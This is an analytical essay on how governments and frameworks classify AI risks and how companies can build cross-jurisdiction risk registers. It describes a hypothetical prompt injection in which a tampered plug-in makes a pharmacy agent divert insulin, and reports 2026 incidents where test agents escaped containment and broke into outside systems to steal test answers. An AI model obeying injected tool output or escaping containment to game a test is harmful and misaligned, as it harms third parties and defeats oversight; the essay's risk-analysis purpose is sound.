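The state laws may encourage developers to write vague frameworks. A large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined, so a precise promise carries more legal risk than a loose one. For example, a company that promises to pause development when a model passes a stated threshold can break its framework more easily than one that says it "may consider" a pause. New York's requirement for detail reduces this problem a little. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a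 second bill with the same title as the RAISE amendment, was introduced on 15 May 2026 and would go further by setting minimum standards for these frameworks.

### Who should define hazard levels

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer (lead writer), Ziosi (2026) and others, defends the Californian approach. It argues that companies hold much of the expertise, and that the technology changes so fast that early rules could lock in bad policy. It therefore recommends that companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and that governments verify what companies say. AEI likewise prefers mandatory transparency to prescriptive rules as a starting point. The Carnegie report discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. That is a reason to read it with some care, though the merits of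 its argument don't depend on who wrote it.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a US policy proposal, would instead have NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners would work inside the companies, with full access to models, and check whether the safeguards match the level.

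The proposal has two precedents. The Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories, largely by how much radioactive material they hold and how far a release could do harm. Biosafety levels run from 1 to 4, and a laboratory that handles the Ebola virus must meet level 4, the strictest. In both cases the company or laboratory doesn't choose its own class.

The comparison fails because a model's hazard can't be measured directly. An inspector can weigh plutonium, and a laboratory knows which virus is in its freezer, but a model's hazard has to be inferred from tests, which can easily be too small to be conclusive, as the example with 20 networks showed. A model may also belong in a high class for cyberattacks and a low one for biology. The proposal's six-month deadline for publishing the levels also looks optimistic, given that Europe's risk management standard, which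 deals with a more familiar subject, is well over a year late.

But these difficulties are about measuring hazards. How much danger the public should accept is a separate question, and expertise in machine learning gives a company no special claim to decide it. A government could set the levels and the safeguards for each, while developers and outside evaluators keep improving the tests. This would keep most of the flexibility that the Carnegie report calls for. SaferAI's results are another reason not to let companies set the levels, since none of the 12 had clearly said how much risk it would accept. If the new laws change that, the difference should be visible in the next round of frameworks.

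Most proposals made in the autumn of 2026 moved towards government standards. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, urged the Senate to let the government, not companies, set binding safety standards. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described a softer idea, in which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they take reasonable steps to prevent harm, though someone would still have to decide what "reasonable" means.

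In October, Senator Maria Cantwell set out six principles for governing frontier AI. *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026) presents them as a basis for legislation. According to *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (Stiffler, 2026), they include mandatory standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers.

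California's SB 53 lets each developer define its own thresholds, but the state may move away from this approach. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations on 18 November that are not yet law. Under them, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training and deployment. It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI that designs its own successors.

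OpenAI wrote that it plans to develop voluntary standards with other laboratories "with or without government support". In September it also proposed shared global measures for classifying incidents (Curi, 2026, *OpenAI proposes AI standards after U.S., China talks*). American and Chinese officials had just discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that reach the level of a national security risk. Such an arrangement needs a common scale, because an event that one government calls a deviation might look like an attack to the other.

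The US federal government sees some models before release, but under an arrangement with no published risk scale. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access up to 30 days in advance. An October article in Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice, partly because the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw two models until 1 July. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Developers therefore cannot look up which test results would lead the government to object.

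## Placing AI agents in the existing categories

An AI agent plans and carries out a task in several steps with limited human direction, so a single event can combine faults that most schemes classify separately. The frontier laws apply to the company that trains a model, but much of what an agent can do depends on the tools and accounts that other companies connect to it.

In a hypothetical example, the pharmacy chain uses an agent to manage its orders from a wholesaler. A manager asks it to "sort out the late ibuprofen delivery", and the agent looks up the parcel with a tracking plug-in from an outside firm. A thief has tampered with the plug-in, so its reply includes an instruction to send the depot's next shipment to a new address. The agent follows the instruction and diverts a hospital's insulin, which it can do because its account on the wholesaler's portal can edit every customer's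 orders.

The manager didn't misuse the agent, although the request was vague enough to cover almost any change to an order. The thief acted maliciously but never used the agent. The agent mistakenly treated text from a plug-in as an instruction from its user, and the wholesaler had issued an account with far too much access. "Misuse" and "system failure" each describe only part of what happened. The hospital that was harmed had never dealt with the pharmacy or its agent.

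Small errors also add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 18% of its 20-step tasks will contain at least one error, though many of those errors may be harmless. A test of single steps would show an error rate of only 1%.

*Governance & Regulation*, part of an online survey of language-model agents, argues that most existing rules, including the EU's risk tiers and NIST's framework, were designed for systems that return an output and leave the decision to a human. The pharmacy's chatbot was such a system, because the customer still had to decide whether to take the ibuprofen, but the agent diverted the insulin before anyone at the pharmacy had seen its plan.

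### Agent risks in China's framework

In version 3.0 of its framework, TC260 lists four entries for agents among the application risks:

| Entry | What it covers | In the insulin case |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | Stolen credentials, impersonation, excessive authority | The account can edit every customer's orders |
| Reasoning and planning | Misread intentions, departures from the task, hijacked goals | The agent takes "sort out" as permission to redirect shipments |
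| Tool calls | Hijacked or poisoned tools, contaminated replies, overload | The plug-in returns the thief's instruction |
| Memory | Improper storage, distortion, contamination, theft | The agent may save the thief's address and use it again |

At least three of the four entries apply to this one event. The plug-in also fits the inherent class's entry on insecure components, which explicitly covers the skills and plug-ins that agents use. The plug-in's maker would naturally record the fault there, while the pharmacy would record it under tool calls. The four entries help an engineer repair the agent by identifying which part went wrong, but they don't identify who was harmed.

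The separate entry on autonomous cyberattacks doesn't cover the insulin case, because the thief, not the agent, planned it. TC260 warns that when isolation, monitoring and limits on a model's behaviour are too weak, its faulty reasoning can lead directly to real actions.

Version 3.0 also has an appendix on managing the risks of agents. It is nine pages long in the Chinese text, much longer than the four entries, so a company that deploys agents in China should read both.

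In China, who pays for harm can also depend on whether an AI agent is software or a robot. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) reports that an opinion of the Supreme People's Court bases liability for generative AI software on fault, not on harm alone. The official commentary adds that greater autonomy raises the duty of care of developers and providers relative to users. The standard is stricter for AI with a physical body. The system in the insulin case would count as software, even though it left a hospital without medicine.

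### Singapore's framework for organisations that deploy agents

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), sets out recommendations, not legal duties, for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. Version 1.5 was released in May and updated on 5 June.

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, which is how freely it can decide how to reach a goal. For example, an agent that can only read stock levels cannot divert a parcel, even if it has complete freedom to plan.

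The framework lists five harmful outcomes:

- erroneous actions
- unauthorised actions
- biased or unfair actions
- data breaches
- disruption to connected systems

Diverting the insulin was clearly an erroneous action. IMDA defines an unauthorised action as one outside the agent's permitted scope or authority. It is harder to say whether the diversion meets that definition, because the portal allowed the change and the manager didn't rule it out in the request. A company that wants to use this label therefore has to write down the agent's permitted scope before an incident.

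IMDA suggests grading the risk using separate factors for impact and likelihood. Impact depends on the field of use, access to sensitive data and external systems, the scope of the agent's actions, and whether anyone can reverse them. Likelihood depends on autonomy, the complexity of the task and the system, exposure to external systems, and reliance on an outside provider. External systems appear on both lists because an agent can harm them and attackers can reach the agent through them. In the insulin case, the portal account raised the impact and the plug-in raised the likelihood.

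Reversibility is a useful addition to the three factors in China's grading principles, but companies can easily judge it too narrowly. One of IMDA's case studies describes Dayos, a software company that uses an agent to handle internal IT requests:

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act without an engineer, with audits every two weeks |
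| 30% | Corrections to links between systems | Diagnose the problem, then wait for an engineer's approval |
| 10% | Security changes, releases of new software | Nothing |

Dayos grades each type of request separately, which is better than giving the whole agent a single grade, but it treats password resets as low in severity and fully reversible. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, an engineer can reverse the reset but can't undo the theft of any data the impostor copied in the meantime. A company should therefore judge whether both the action and the resulting harm can be reversed.

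IMDA also covers risks that arise between agents. For instance, pricing agents at competing companies might observe each other's prices and settle on higher ones, although nobody told them to collude. This would resemble the structural risks that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described in 2019 more than misuse or an ordinary malfunction, since each agent would be working as intended.

The *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*, from Singapore's government technology agency (GovTech), separates the baseline risks of all agents from the risks of particular capabilities, and maps each risk to technical controls. If the pharmacy later let its agent make payments, it could start its review with the risks of that capability.

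### NIST's categories and Berkeley's profile

None of the 12 risks in NIST's generative AI profile is specific to agents, so the pharmacy would have to divide the insulin case among several of them. The tampered plug-in belongs under value chain and component integration, the hidden instruction under information security, and any excessive trust in the agent under human-AI configuration. None of these headings directly covers the excessive permission, which was the problem the pharmacy could have fixed most easily.

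A profile from the University of California, Berkeley, extends NIST's framework to systems that plan over several steps and act with less human oversight. PPC Land reports that the profile's agent-specific threats include unsupervised execution, reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task) and self-proliferation (an agent spreading copies of itself). Including self-proliferation partly fills a gap in NIST's list, which omits loss of control. A company that already keeps its records under NIST's four functions can add these risks without starting again.

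### General-purpose agents under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act doesn't define an AI agent. The European Commission says on its AI Act Service Desk website that agents are not a separate category and that the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are sufficient to cover them. An agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model and counts as an AI system itself, so the rules for both can apply. The Commission calls its views on agents preliminary.

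The Commission notes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in whether it designates the model as posing systemic risk. A model trained with less computing power than the Act's threshold could therefore face the strictest duties for models because of what it can do as an agent.

At the system level, an agent's intended purpose is hard to determine when its provider advertises it for any office task. To keep the agent out of the high-risk class, the provider has to consistently exclude hiring, credit scoring and the other listed uses in its terms, advertising and instructions.

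Even a clear exclusion may not be enough, because the agent chooses some of its own steps. If an employer tells it to "fill the warehouse vacancy", the agent may rank the applicants, which is a high-risk use that the employer did not request. Under Article 25, the employer would become the system's provider if it changed the system's intended purpose, but it is doubtful that such a request does so.

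The provider is safer relying on a technical limit than on an argument about who chose the purpose. IMDA advises companies to block an agent's access to a tool rather than just instruct the agent not to use it. For example, the provider could prevent the agent from opening applicants' files. If the agent can still open them, the provider should treat ranking applicants as reasonably foreseeable and test for it.

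The Commission also points to the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, which may require safeguards in an agent's design. For example, an agent whose only goal is to sell subscriptions may find that frightening elderly customers increases sales, even though its developer never suggested this.

### The test-environment incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had left its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Next Web, the agent ran on two OpenAI models and was trying to steal the answers to its test. Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

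The OpenAI case is a good test of the schemes because no criminal directed the agent and it wasn't yet working for a customer.

| Scheme | Where the OpenAI case belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| China's framework 3.0 | Behaviour that departs from expectations (inherent) and autonomous cyberattack (application) | The model broke its limits and attacked a real system |
| Singapore's framework | Unauthorised action and data breach | The agent entered systems outside its permitted scope to obtain hidden answers |
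| NIST's generative AI profile | Information security | The profile has no entry for loss of control |
| Berkeley's profile | Reward hacking and unsupervised execution | The agent sought a better score by forbidden means |
| EU rules for systems | Probably no class | The test agent had no intended purpose on the market |
| EU Code of Practice, for models | Loss of control and cyber offence | The event is a warning sign for both, even if its own scale was too small |
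| California's SB 53 | Not a critical safety incident on the ground of loss of control | Nobody died or suffered bodily injury |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malfunction | The agent departed from what its developer intended |

No scheme in the table fully describes the event with a single entry. TC260 comes closest. Its entry on behaviour that departs from expectations describes such a case, without naming a company, but covering the event fully still takes two linked entries in different classes.

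The label "loss of control" is also open to dispute. Tech Policy Press reports that experts saw the OpenAI case as an example of that risk. The European Commission convened its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss "incidents of loss of control of models". Under Bengio and colleagues' stricter definition, a breach that the developer can stop doesn't qualify. On Apollo's scale, it would probably count as a deviation. A company should therefore write down which definition it uses before it reports that it has had no loss of control.

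### The dispute over the research exemption

The EU's AI Office requested information from both companies after judging the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission's first requests under its new powers covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. For example, the Commission asked whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

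*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. The Commission said it had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies, so it had not found that either company broke the law.

Whether it can do so depends partly on an exemption in Article 2. The exemption covers research, testing and development of a system or model before it goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Some lawyers argue that it covers both incidents because they happened during tests.

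The argument that the agents were in the real world once they entered other organisations' systems is weak. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, run outside a laboratory to gather data. Neither company set out to run such a trial on Hugging Face or the other organisations.

A better argument, suggested by Bloomberg's sources, whom Stanciuc cites, is that the incidents could show a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks covers those that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. If the exemption covered everything before release, the word "development" would add little to Article 55. The companies can answer that Article 55 applies to a model only once it is on the market, and that the exemption was meant to protect the period before that.

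The release date of each model therefore matters. A provider testing a model that it already sold in the EU would struggle to invoke the exemption for work before release. If the model was unreleased, the Commission would have the harder task of showing that the provider's duties for its existing models extend to its work on the next one.

*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the exemption also has limits for academics. Researchers may be liable under the Act, on this reading, if they publish their models or code alongside a paper on platforms such as GitHub or Hugging Face, even though the Act states that it aims not to interfere with science. It would be odd for the Act to cover these researchers but not a company whose unreleased model broke into the same platform. This supports amending the exemption more than it supports reading it narrowly,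 because the researchers acted deliberately, unlike a company whose model escapes.

The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. Harm there would strengthen its case, since a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market. But such harm may not be essential, because the duty is to assess risks, and an attack on an American company can reveal a poor assessment just as well.

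If the exemption does cover these tests, the Act has a serious gap, because it would impose no duties at a stage when developers often test a model's most dangerous abilities before adding all its safeguards. Laws against computer intrusion would still apply, but they often depend on a person's intent, which may be missing when the agent chose the target. Legislators could close the gap with a narrow rule that requires secure containment and incident reports for tests of the most capable models, without regulating other research.

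### Recording an agent's risk

A company can avoid much of the argument over categories by recording the cause, action, permission and harm in separate columns.

| Column | Question | Insulin case | OpenAI case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | What led to the action? | A vague request, a tampered plug-in and a model that obeyed it | The agent pursued a better test score |
| Action | What did the agent do? | It redirected a shipment | It entered another company's systems |
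| Permission | What allowed the action? | An account that could edit every customer's orders | No permission: the agent got past the limits of its test environment |
| Harm | Who suffered, and how? | Hospital patients faced a shortage of insulin | Hugging Face suffered a security breach |

The two events need different remedies because they differ in the permission column. The wholesaler can prevent a repeat of the insulin case by restricting the account to the pharmacy's own orders, even if the agent remains as easy to deceive. OpenAI's agent acted without permission, so there is none to revoke, and the remedy has to be stronger containment and better monitoring.

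For a risk that hasn't yet led to harm, the pharmacy should fill in the columns in a different order:

1. **List the permissions.** The agent can read stock levels, track parcels and edit orders. The company can complete this list, whereas nobody can list every possible cause.
2. **Find the worst action each permission allows.** Reading stock levels could leak business data. Editing orders could leave a hospital without medicine.
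3. **Identify the harm and everyone it could affect.** This includes people who have no contract with the company.
4. **Look for causes.** Include vague requests, model errors, tampered tools, stored information and other agents. An entry can have several causes, each with its own category.
5. **Restrict the permission, then grade the residual risk.** The pharmacy could limit the agent to its own orders and require a person to approve any change of address.

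Human approval gives little protection if the person approves automatically. IMDA suggests monitoring how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take. If a manager approves 300 changes in a day, spends three seconds on each and rejects none, the company should not count those approvals as a safeguard. It could insert a few deliberately wrong requests to see how many the manager catches.

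The log must also show who acted. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to a responsible person or department, and recording whether it acts independently or on someone's behalf. If the pharmacy's agent diverts insulin using the manager's password, the wholesaler's log will attribute the diversion to the manager. The agent should never have more access than the person who authorises it.

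The cause column may be hard to fill in when outside suppliers are involved. *Governance & Regulation* cites a survey of 30 deployed agent systems, which found that most developers disclose little about safety and evaluations. The pharmacy's contract should therefore give it access to records of the agent's tool calls and require notice of model updates. Without those records, the pharmacy might know that the agent changed an address but not whether the instruction came from the manager, the model or the plug-in.

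## Building one risk register for several countries

A risk register lists the risks a company has found, with their grades, measures, owners and evidence. A company that sells AI in the EU, the US and China can avoid duplicate work by keeping one register for all three, because most entries in separate registers would describe the same faults under different names. But a single register also makes it easier to overlook differences between the rules, so the company needs to know how well the rules' categories match.

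### What comparisons have found

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* compares eight government policies with 16 policies from nine AI developers. The research team read every line, extracted each risk, and merged risks that differed only in wording. For example, OpenAI and Google both restricted unqualified legal, medical and financial advice, so these became shared categories. Accounting became a separate category because it appeared only in Google's policy for its Gemma models. The team did this by hand to avoid errors that a language model might introduce.

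They ended up with 314 detailed categories in four top classes:

| Class | Detailed categories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System and operational risks | 38 | Malware, automated decisions about people |
| Content safety risks | 79 | Harassment, child sexual abuse material |
| Societal risks | 52 | Fraud, political manipulation |
| Legal and rights-related risks | 145 | Privacy violations, discrimination |

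The total of 314 overstates the number of distinct kinds of risk, because 132 of the categories come from combining one list with another. The team combined each kind of privacy violation with each type of sensitive data, which gave 72 categories, and each discriminatory act with each of 20 protected characteristics, which gave 60. A policy that names one more characteristic therefore adds several categories without adding a new kind of risk.

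Between the four classes and the 314 categories is a middle level of 45 groups. The study reports that the EU, the US and China share seven of these groups, but its text names ten:

- automated decisions about people
- systems that operate unsafely without human control
- legal, medical, financial and similar professional advice
- unfair conduct in markets
- misrepresentation
- breaches of particular rights, such as intellectual property
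- invasions of privacy
- use of sensitive data
- discrimination
- other crimes and unlawful acts

Whichever number is right, the finding describes policies as of 2024. Five of the eight government policies were Chinese and two were European (the AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law). The only American one was President Biden's 2023 executive order, which has since been revoked, so the comparison no longer includes any US policy in force. AIR 2024 also covered no state laws, though many binding US rules come from the states and there is still no comprehensive federal AI statute, as *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) points out.

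Other sources have changed too. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, and China has turned its basic requirements for generative AI into a national standard, GB/T 45654. OpenAI had replaced one of the two usage policies in the sample before the study appeared.

*AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) turned the 314 categories into 5,694 prompts and tested 22 models on them. Refusal rates ranged from 15% for DBRX Instruct to 89% for Claude 3 Sonnet. These models are long out of date, but the method still shows how hard it is to turn a legal category into a test. For automated decision-making, some prompts included made-up résumés. A model scored 1 if it refused and 0 if it helped, even if it added an ethical warning.

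That makes the benchmark a poor test for hiring software, because a model that refuses to look at any résumé gets full marks and one that ranks applicants fairly gets none. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that refusing everything may not be ideal. Their comparison with three other leading benchmarks is more useful to a developer. The broadest covered 32 of the 45 groups, and none tested automated decision-making. A model may therefore score well on a general safety benchmark without being tested for the risk that matters most in hiring.

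### The MIT repository and newer crosswalks

The AI Risk Repository, a database of 1,725 risks that Slattery and colleagues maintain, is a better starting point today. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* sorts them into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The hiring examples below are invented.

| Domain | Subdomains | Example in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | Software ranks women below equally qualified men |
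| Privacy and security | 2 | A chatbot tells one applicant another's salary |
| Misinformation | 2 | A summary credits an applicant with a degree she doesn't have |
| Malicious actors | 3 | Fraudsters write fake job adverts to collect identity documents |
| Human-computer interaction | 2 | Recruiters accept a ranking without reading the applications |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 6 | Recruiters lose their jobs |
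| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | The software works badly on applications in Polish |

MIT's team has also worked with CSET to map more than 1,000 governance documents to several taxonomies, including one of AI risks, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026). A developer can use the results to find laws that mention a risk, but still has to read each law to learn whether it requires anything.

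In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (July 2026), Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar provide a crosswalk (a table that matches one scheme's categories to another's) that covers all three jurisdictions. They map the categories of their audit company, Eticas, to 18 frameworks and mark each match as close, weaker or missing. They prefer "named gaps over weak matches". They found that their taxonomy directly covers seven of NIST's 12 generative AI risks, partially covers four, and has a gap for intellectual property. Marking the gap helps users more than forcing a match would, because it shows a company that it has to look elsewhere to cover that risk.

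The crosswalk's Chinese column uses version 2.0 of TC260's framework and matches only broad categories. It has no entry for environmental impact, although version 2.0 discusses pressure on resources and energy. An empty cell can mean that a scheme omits the risk, or only that nobody compared the texts closely enough. A register should therefore use different marks for "no such category", "does not apply to this product" and "not yet checked".

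### A crosswalk of eight risks

In the table below, a match is full if the scheme names the risk and covers its common forms, partial if it covers only some forms or some systems, and missing if it has no category for it. The EU column covers the AI Act and its Code of Practice, the NIST column covers the main framework and the generative AI profile, and the Chinese column covers TC260's framework. The Chinese entries on false content, labour and energy use wording from versions 1.0 and 2.0.

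| Risk | EU | NIST | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | **Partial**: some banned practices, attacks on high-risk systems, weapons and cyber risks of frontier models | **Full**: weapons, information security, abusive content | **Full**: application risks, with poisoning and injection attacks under inherent risks |
| System failure | **Partial**: accuracy and robustness of high-risk systems | **Full**: confabulation, validity and reliability | **Full**: hallucination, weak robustness |
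| Loss of control | **Partial**: frontier models only | **Missing** from the 12 risks | **Full**: entries in all three classes |
| Discrimination | **Partial**: high-risk systems and a few bans | **Full**: harmful bias or homogenisation | **Full**: bias and discrimination |
| Privacy | **Partial**: the GDPR covers most of it | **Full**: data privacy | **Full**: improper data processing |
| Information harms | **Partial**: labels for synthetic content, manipulation by frontier models | **Full**: information integrity, confabulation | **Full**: false content, information cocoons |
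| Labour | **Partial**: hiring and management of workers, but not job loss | **Missing** from the 12 risks | **Partial**: falling demand for labour |
| Environment | **Partial**: serious environmental harm counts as an incident | **Full**: environmental impacts | **Full**: pressure on resources and energy |

The AI Act has no full matches in the crosswalk because it regulates particular uses and models instead of listing risks. Its rules on accuracy and bias still apply in full to high-risk systems, and breaking them can lead to fines. China's framework has the most full matches but carries no penalties of its own. The crosswalk therefore helps a company find the right heading in each scheme, but a company that set its compliance budget by the number of full matches would get its priorities almost backwards.

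### Recording each risk once

Suppose a software vendor sells a hiring assistant to employers in the EU, the US and China. The assistant ranks applicants, writes a short summary of each application and answers applicants' questions in a chat window. It is built on another company's open-weight model, which the vendor can run on its own servers in all three markets.

The vendor can fill in its register in four steps:

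1. **Describe the risk once, in plain words.** Record the hazard, its cause, the people affected and the harm, without using any scheme's terms.
2. **Attach each scheme's category and grade.** Note the version of the scheme as well.
3. **Apply the strictest relevant duty.** This works where the duties point in the same direction and differ only in how far they go.
4. **Keep conflicting duties separate.** Where one country requires what another forbids, the product needs a different version for each.

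*RiskNet* (2026), a research dataset of AI incidents, already uses a similar structure. It lists each incident once, with a risk level from the AI Act, one or more tags from the MIT taxonomy and a tag for its cause. If the EU moved a use to another risk level, the researchers could change that label without rewriting the incident's description.

Here are four rows from the vendor's register. All the numbers are invented.

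| | Hazard | Cause | People affected and harm | Vendor's limit | First test | After the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The ranking penalises career breaks | The vendor's prompt asks the model to reward "continuous experience" | Women, who take more career breaks, miss interviews | Women's shortlisting rate at least 80% of men's | 18% of women, 24% of men (75%) | 21% of women, 23% of men (91%) |
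| 2 | Summaries invent or omit qualifications | The base model confabulates | Applicants miss interviews they should have had | 1% of summaries | 24 of 2,000 (1.2%) | 6 of 2,000 (0.3%) |
| 3 | The model obeys instructions hidden in a CV | It doesn't reliably separate instructions from other text | Honest applicants lose places to cheats | 5% of attacks succeed | 57 of 300 (19%) | 6 of 300 (2%) |
| 4 | The chat reveals other applicants' details | All conversations share one memory | Applicants lose their privacy, and a current employer may learn of a job search | 0.1% of chats | 6 of 3,000 (0.2%) | 0 of 3,000 |

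The vendor deleted the phrase from its prompt, showed the source passage next to each claim in a summary, removed invisible text from CVs and gave each applicant's chat a separate memory. The fourth result only just meets the limit, because 3,000 chats without a leak are just enough for the vendor to be 95% confident that the true leak rate is below 0.1%.

The cause column shows who can fix each problem. The vendor alone caused the first and fourth. The second and third start in the base model, so the vendor can reduce them but needs the model's maker to correct them properly. The vendor should repeat the tests for those two whenever it installs a new version of the model.

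The limit in the first row comes from an old American rule of thumb that a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate suggests discrimination. Meeting this limit does not guarantee legal protection. A European court could find discrimination even when a group's selection rate is 91% of the highest group's, if the vendor knew of the gap and could easily have closed it.

### Attaching categories and grades

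The vendor now adds the headings from each scheme. The last column applies the four grades of the Chinese industry standard YD/T 7173 to the results of the first test and the harm to applicants.

| | EU | NIST | China's framework | YD/T 7173 grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Career breaks | Bias in data and outputs | Harmful bias or homogenisation | Bias and discrimination | High |
| 2. Wrong summaries | Accuracy | Confabulation | Hallucination | Medium |
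| 3. Hidden instructions | Cybersecurity | Information security | Injection attacks | Medium |
| 4. Leaks in the chat | Mainly the GDPR | Data privacy | Improper data processing | High |

Only the YD/T grade applies to a single row of the register. The AI Act grades the whole system, so the vendor should record "high-risk" once, at the top. The system is high-risk because hiring is on the Act's list of sensitive uses and the exemption for minor tasks doesn't cover systems that profile people, as *Global AI Regulations for FAIR and Ethics in High-Risk Use Cases* (2026) notes. TC260's framework also grades the whole system, while NIST supplies no grades.

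The chat window adds a second EU classification, under the AI Act's transparency rules, because people interact with it directly. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) built an online tool for classifying systems under the Act and evaluated it with 78 practitioners at a large company. They designed the tool so that a system can be both high-risk and subject to the transparency rules. A register with only one field for the EU class would force the vendor to leave out one of these classifications.

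### The resulting duties and dates

Under the AI Act, the vendor is the provider of the hiring assistant, and the employers are its deployers. The duties for general-purpose models stay with the company that made the base model, unless the vendor modifies the model heavily enough to become a model provider itself.

| Market | In force in December 2026 | Still to come |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Tell applicants that they are chatting with AI, and mark generated text. Follow the GDPR | From 2 December 2027: all high-risk duties, including risk management, bias checks, logs, human oversight and registration |
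| US | Follow laws against discrimination in employment. In New York City, an outside auditor must check automated hiring tools for bias every year. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned discriminatory uses of AI in hiring | From 1 January 2027: Colorado's transparency and record-keeping duties, if they cover the product and a court challenge doesn't delay them |
| China | Follow the Personal Information Protection Law, and label AI-generated content. File with the authorities and assess safety if the chat counts as a public service that can shape opinion | No fixed date: a formal standard on grading AI applications |

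Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the December 2027 date covers employment. The vendor still has legal obligations in the year before that date, because the GDPR and American discrimination law already apply to the first row of its register.

In China, the vendor has to check the rules on generative AI and also the older 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms, which may cover software that ranks people. According to *Global AI Regulations for FAIR and Ethics in High-Risk Use Cases*, companies had filed more than 1,400 algorithms with the Chinese regulator by January 2026, of which 64% were for recommendation and 12% for generative AI.

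The strictest version of a duty often combines parts of several laws. The EU lets a vendor test its own system for bias, but the test has to cover every group that the system might treat unfairly, including older and disabled applicants. New York City requires an independent audit every year, but the audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity. A vendor that hires an independent auditor each year to test for all the groups covered by the EU requirement can use one report in both markets.

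No law requires the vendor to apply its strictest duty in every market. The vendor should extend a foreign duty to other markets if doing so protects applicants there or saves the cost of a second procedure. Telling applicants that they are talking to AI costs almost nothing, so it makes sense in all three markets. Registration in the EU database has no purpose for a version sold only in Ohio.

Some duties conflict, and applying the stricter one to every version would be a mistake. If the Chinese version needs a safety assessment, the vendor has to test its output for content that harms the national image or undermines national unity. A filter built for that test might delete an applicant's past work for a Tibetan rights group from her summary. In the EU, the same deletion could disadvantage her because of her political opinions, which the EU Charter protects. The two versions therefore need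 separate filters and tests. The vendor should also check the European version for refusals that the base model's maker built in, since these would be present even without a filter.

Much of the evidence can still be shared across schemes. In its example of an AI credit-scoring system, *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) uses one set of documents for the AI Act, NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001: model documentation, bias and performance tests, decision logs and an assessment of fundamental rights. The hiring vendor could do the same with its test of 2,000 summaries if each scheme's entry links to the test and gives the product version tested.

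### One word with several meanings

"Discrimination" appears in all three columns of the crosswalk, but the Chinese and EU entries differ in scope. GB/T 45654 checks whether generated content is discriminatory, for example whether a chatbot insults people from a certain region. EU law also covers discriminatory decisions, such as who gets a job interview. The hiring assistant could rank women lower and still pass the Chinese test on this point, as long as it never wrote an offensive sentence.

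Before the vendor accepts two categories as a match, it should write down both definitions and try them on two examples. The first should clearly belong in both categories, such as a summary that calls an applicant too old for the job. The second should be a borderline case, such as a polite summary attached to an unfair ranking. If the second example fits only one definition, the match is partial, and the vendor needs a separate test for the part the definitions don't share.

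Teams can also make the opposite error and miss that two terms describe the same risk. The second row of the register is called "confabulation" in the US and "hallucination" in China. If two teams recorded it separately, the vendor might count one fault twice and pay for two fixes. The plain description in the first step of the procedure prevents this, because both teams would recognise a summary with an invented degree as the same fault.

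### Grades that look equal

The hiring assistant is "high-risk" in the EU, and the first row of its register is "high" under YD/T 7173. These grades are not comparable, though a spreadsheet could easily sort them together. The YD/T grade should fall after the first successful fix, but the AI Act's grade would stay the same even if the vendor removed every fault. As *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains, the Act's levels rest on an abstract assessment by the legislator and the European Commission, so they don't depend on measurements of this particular product.

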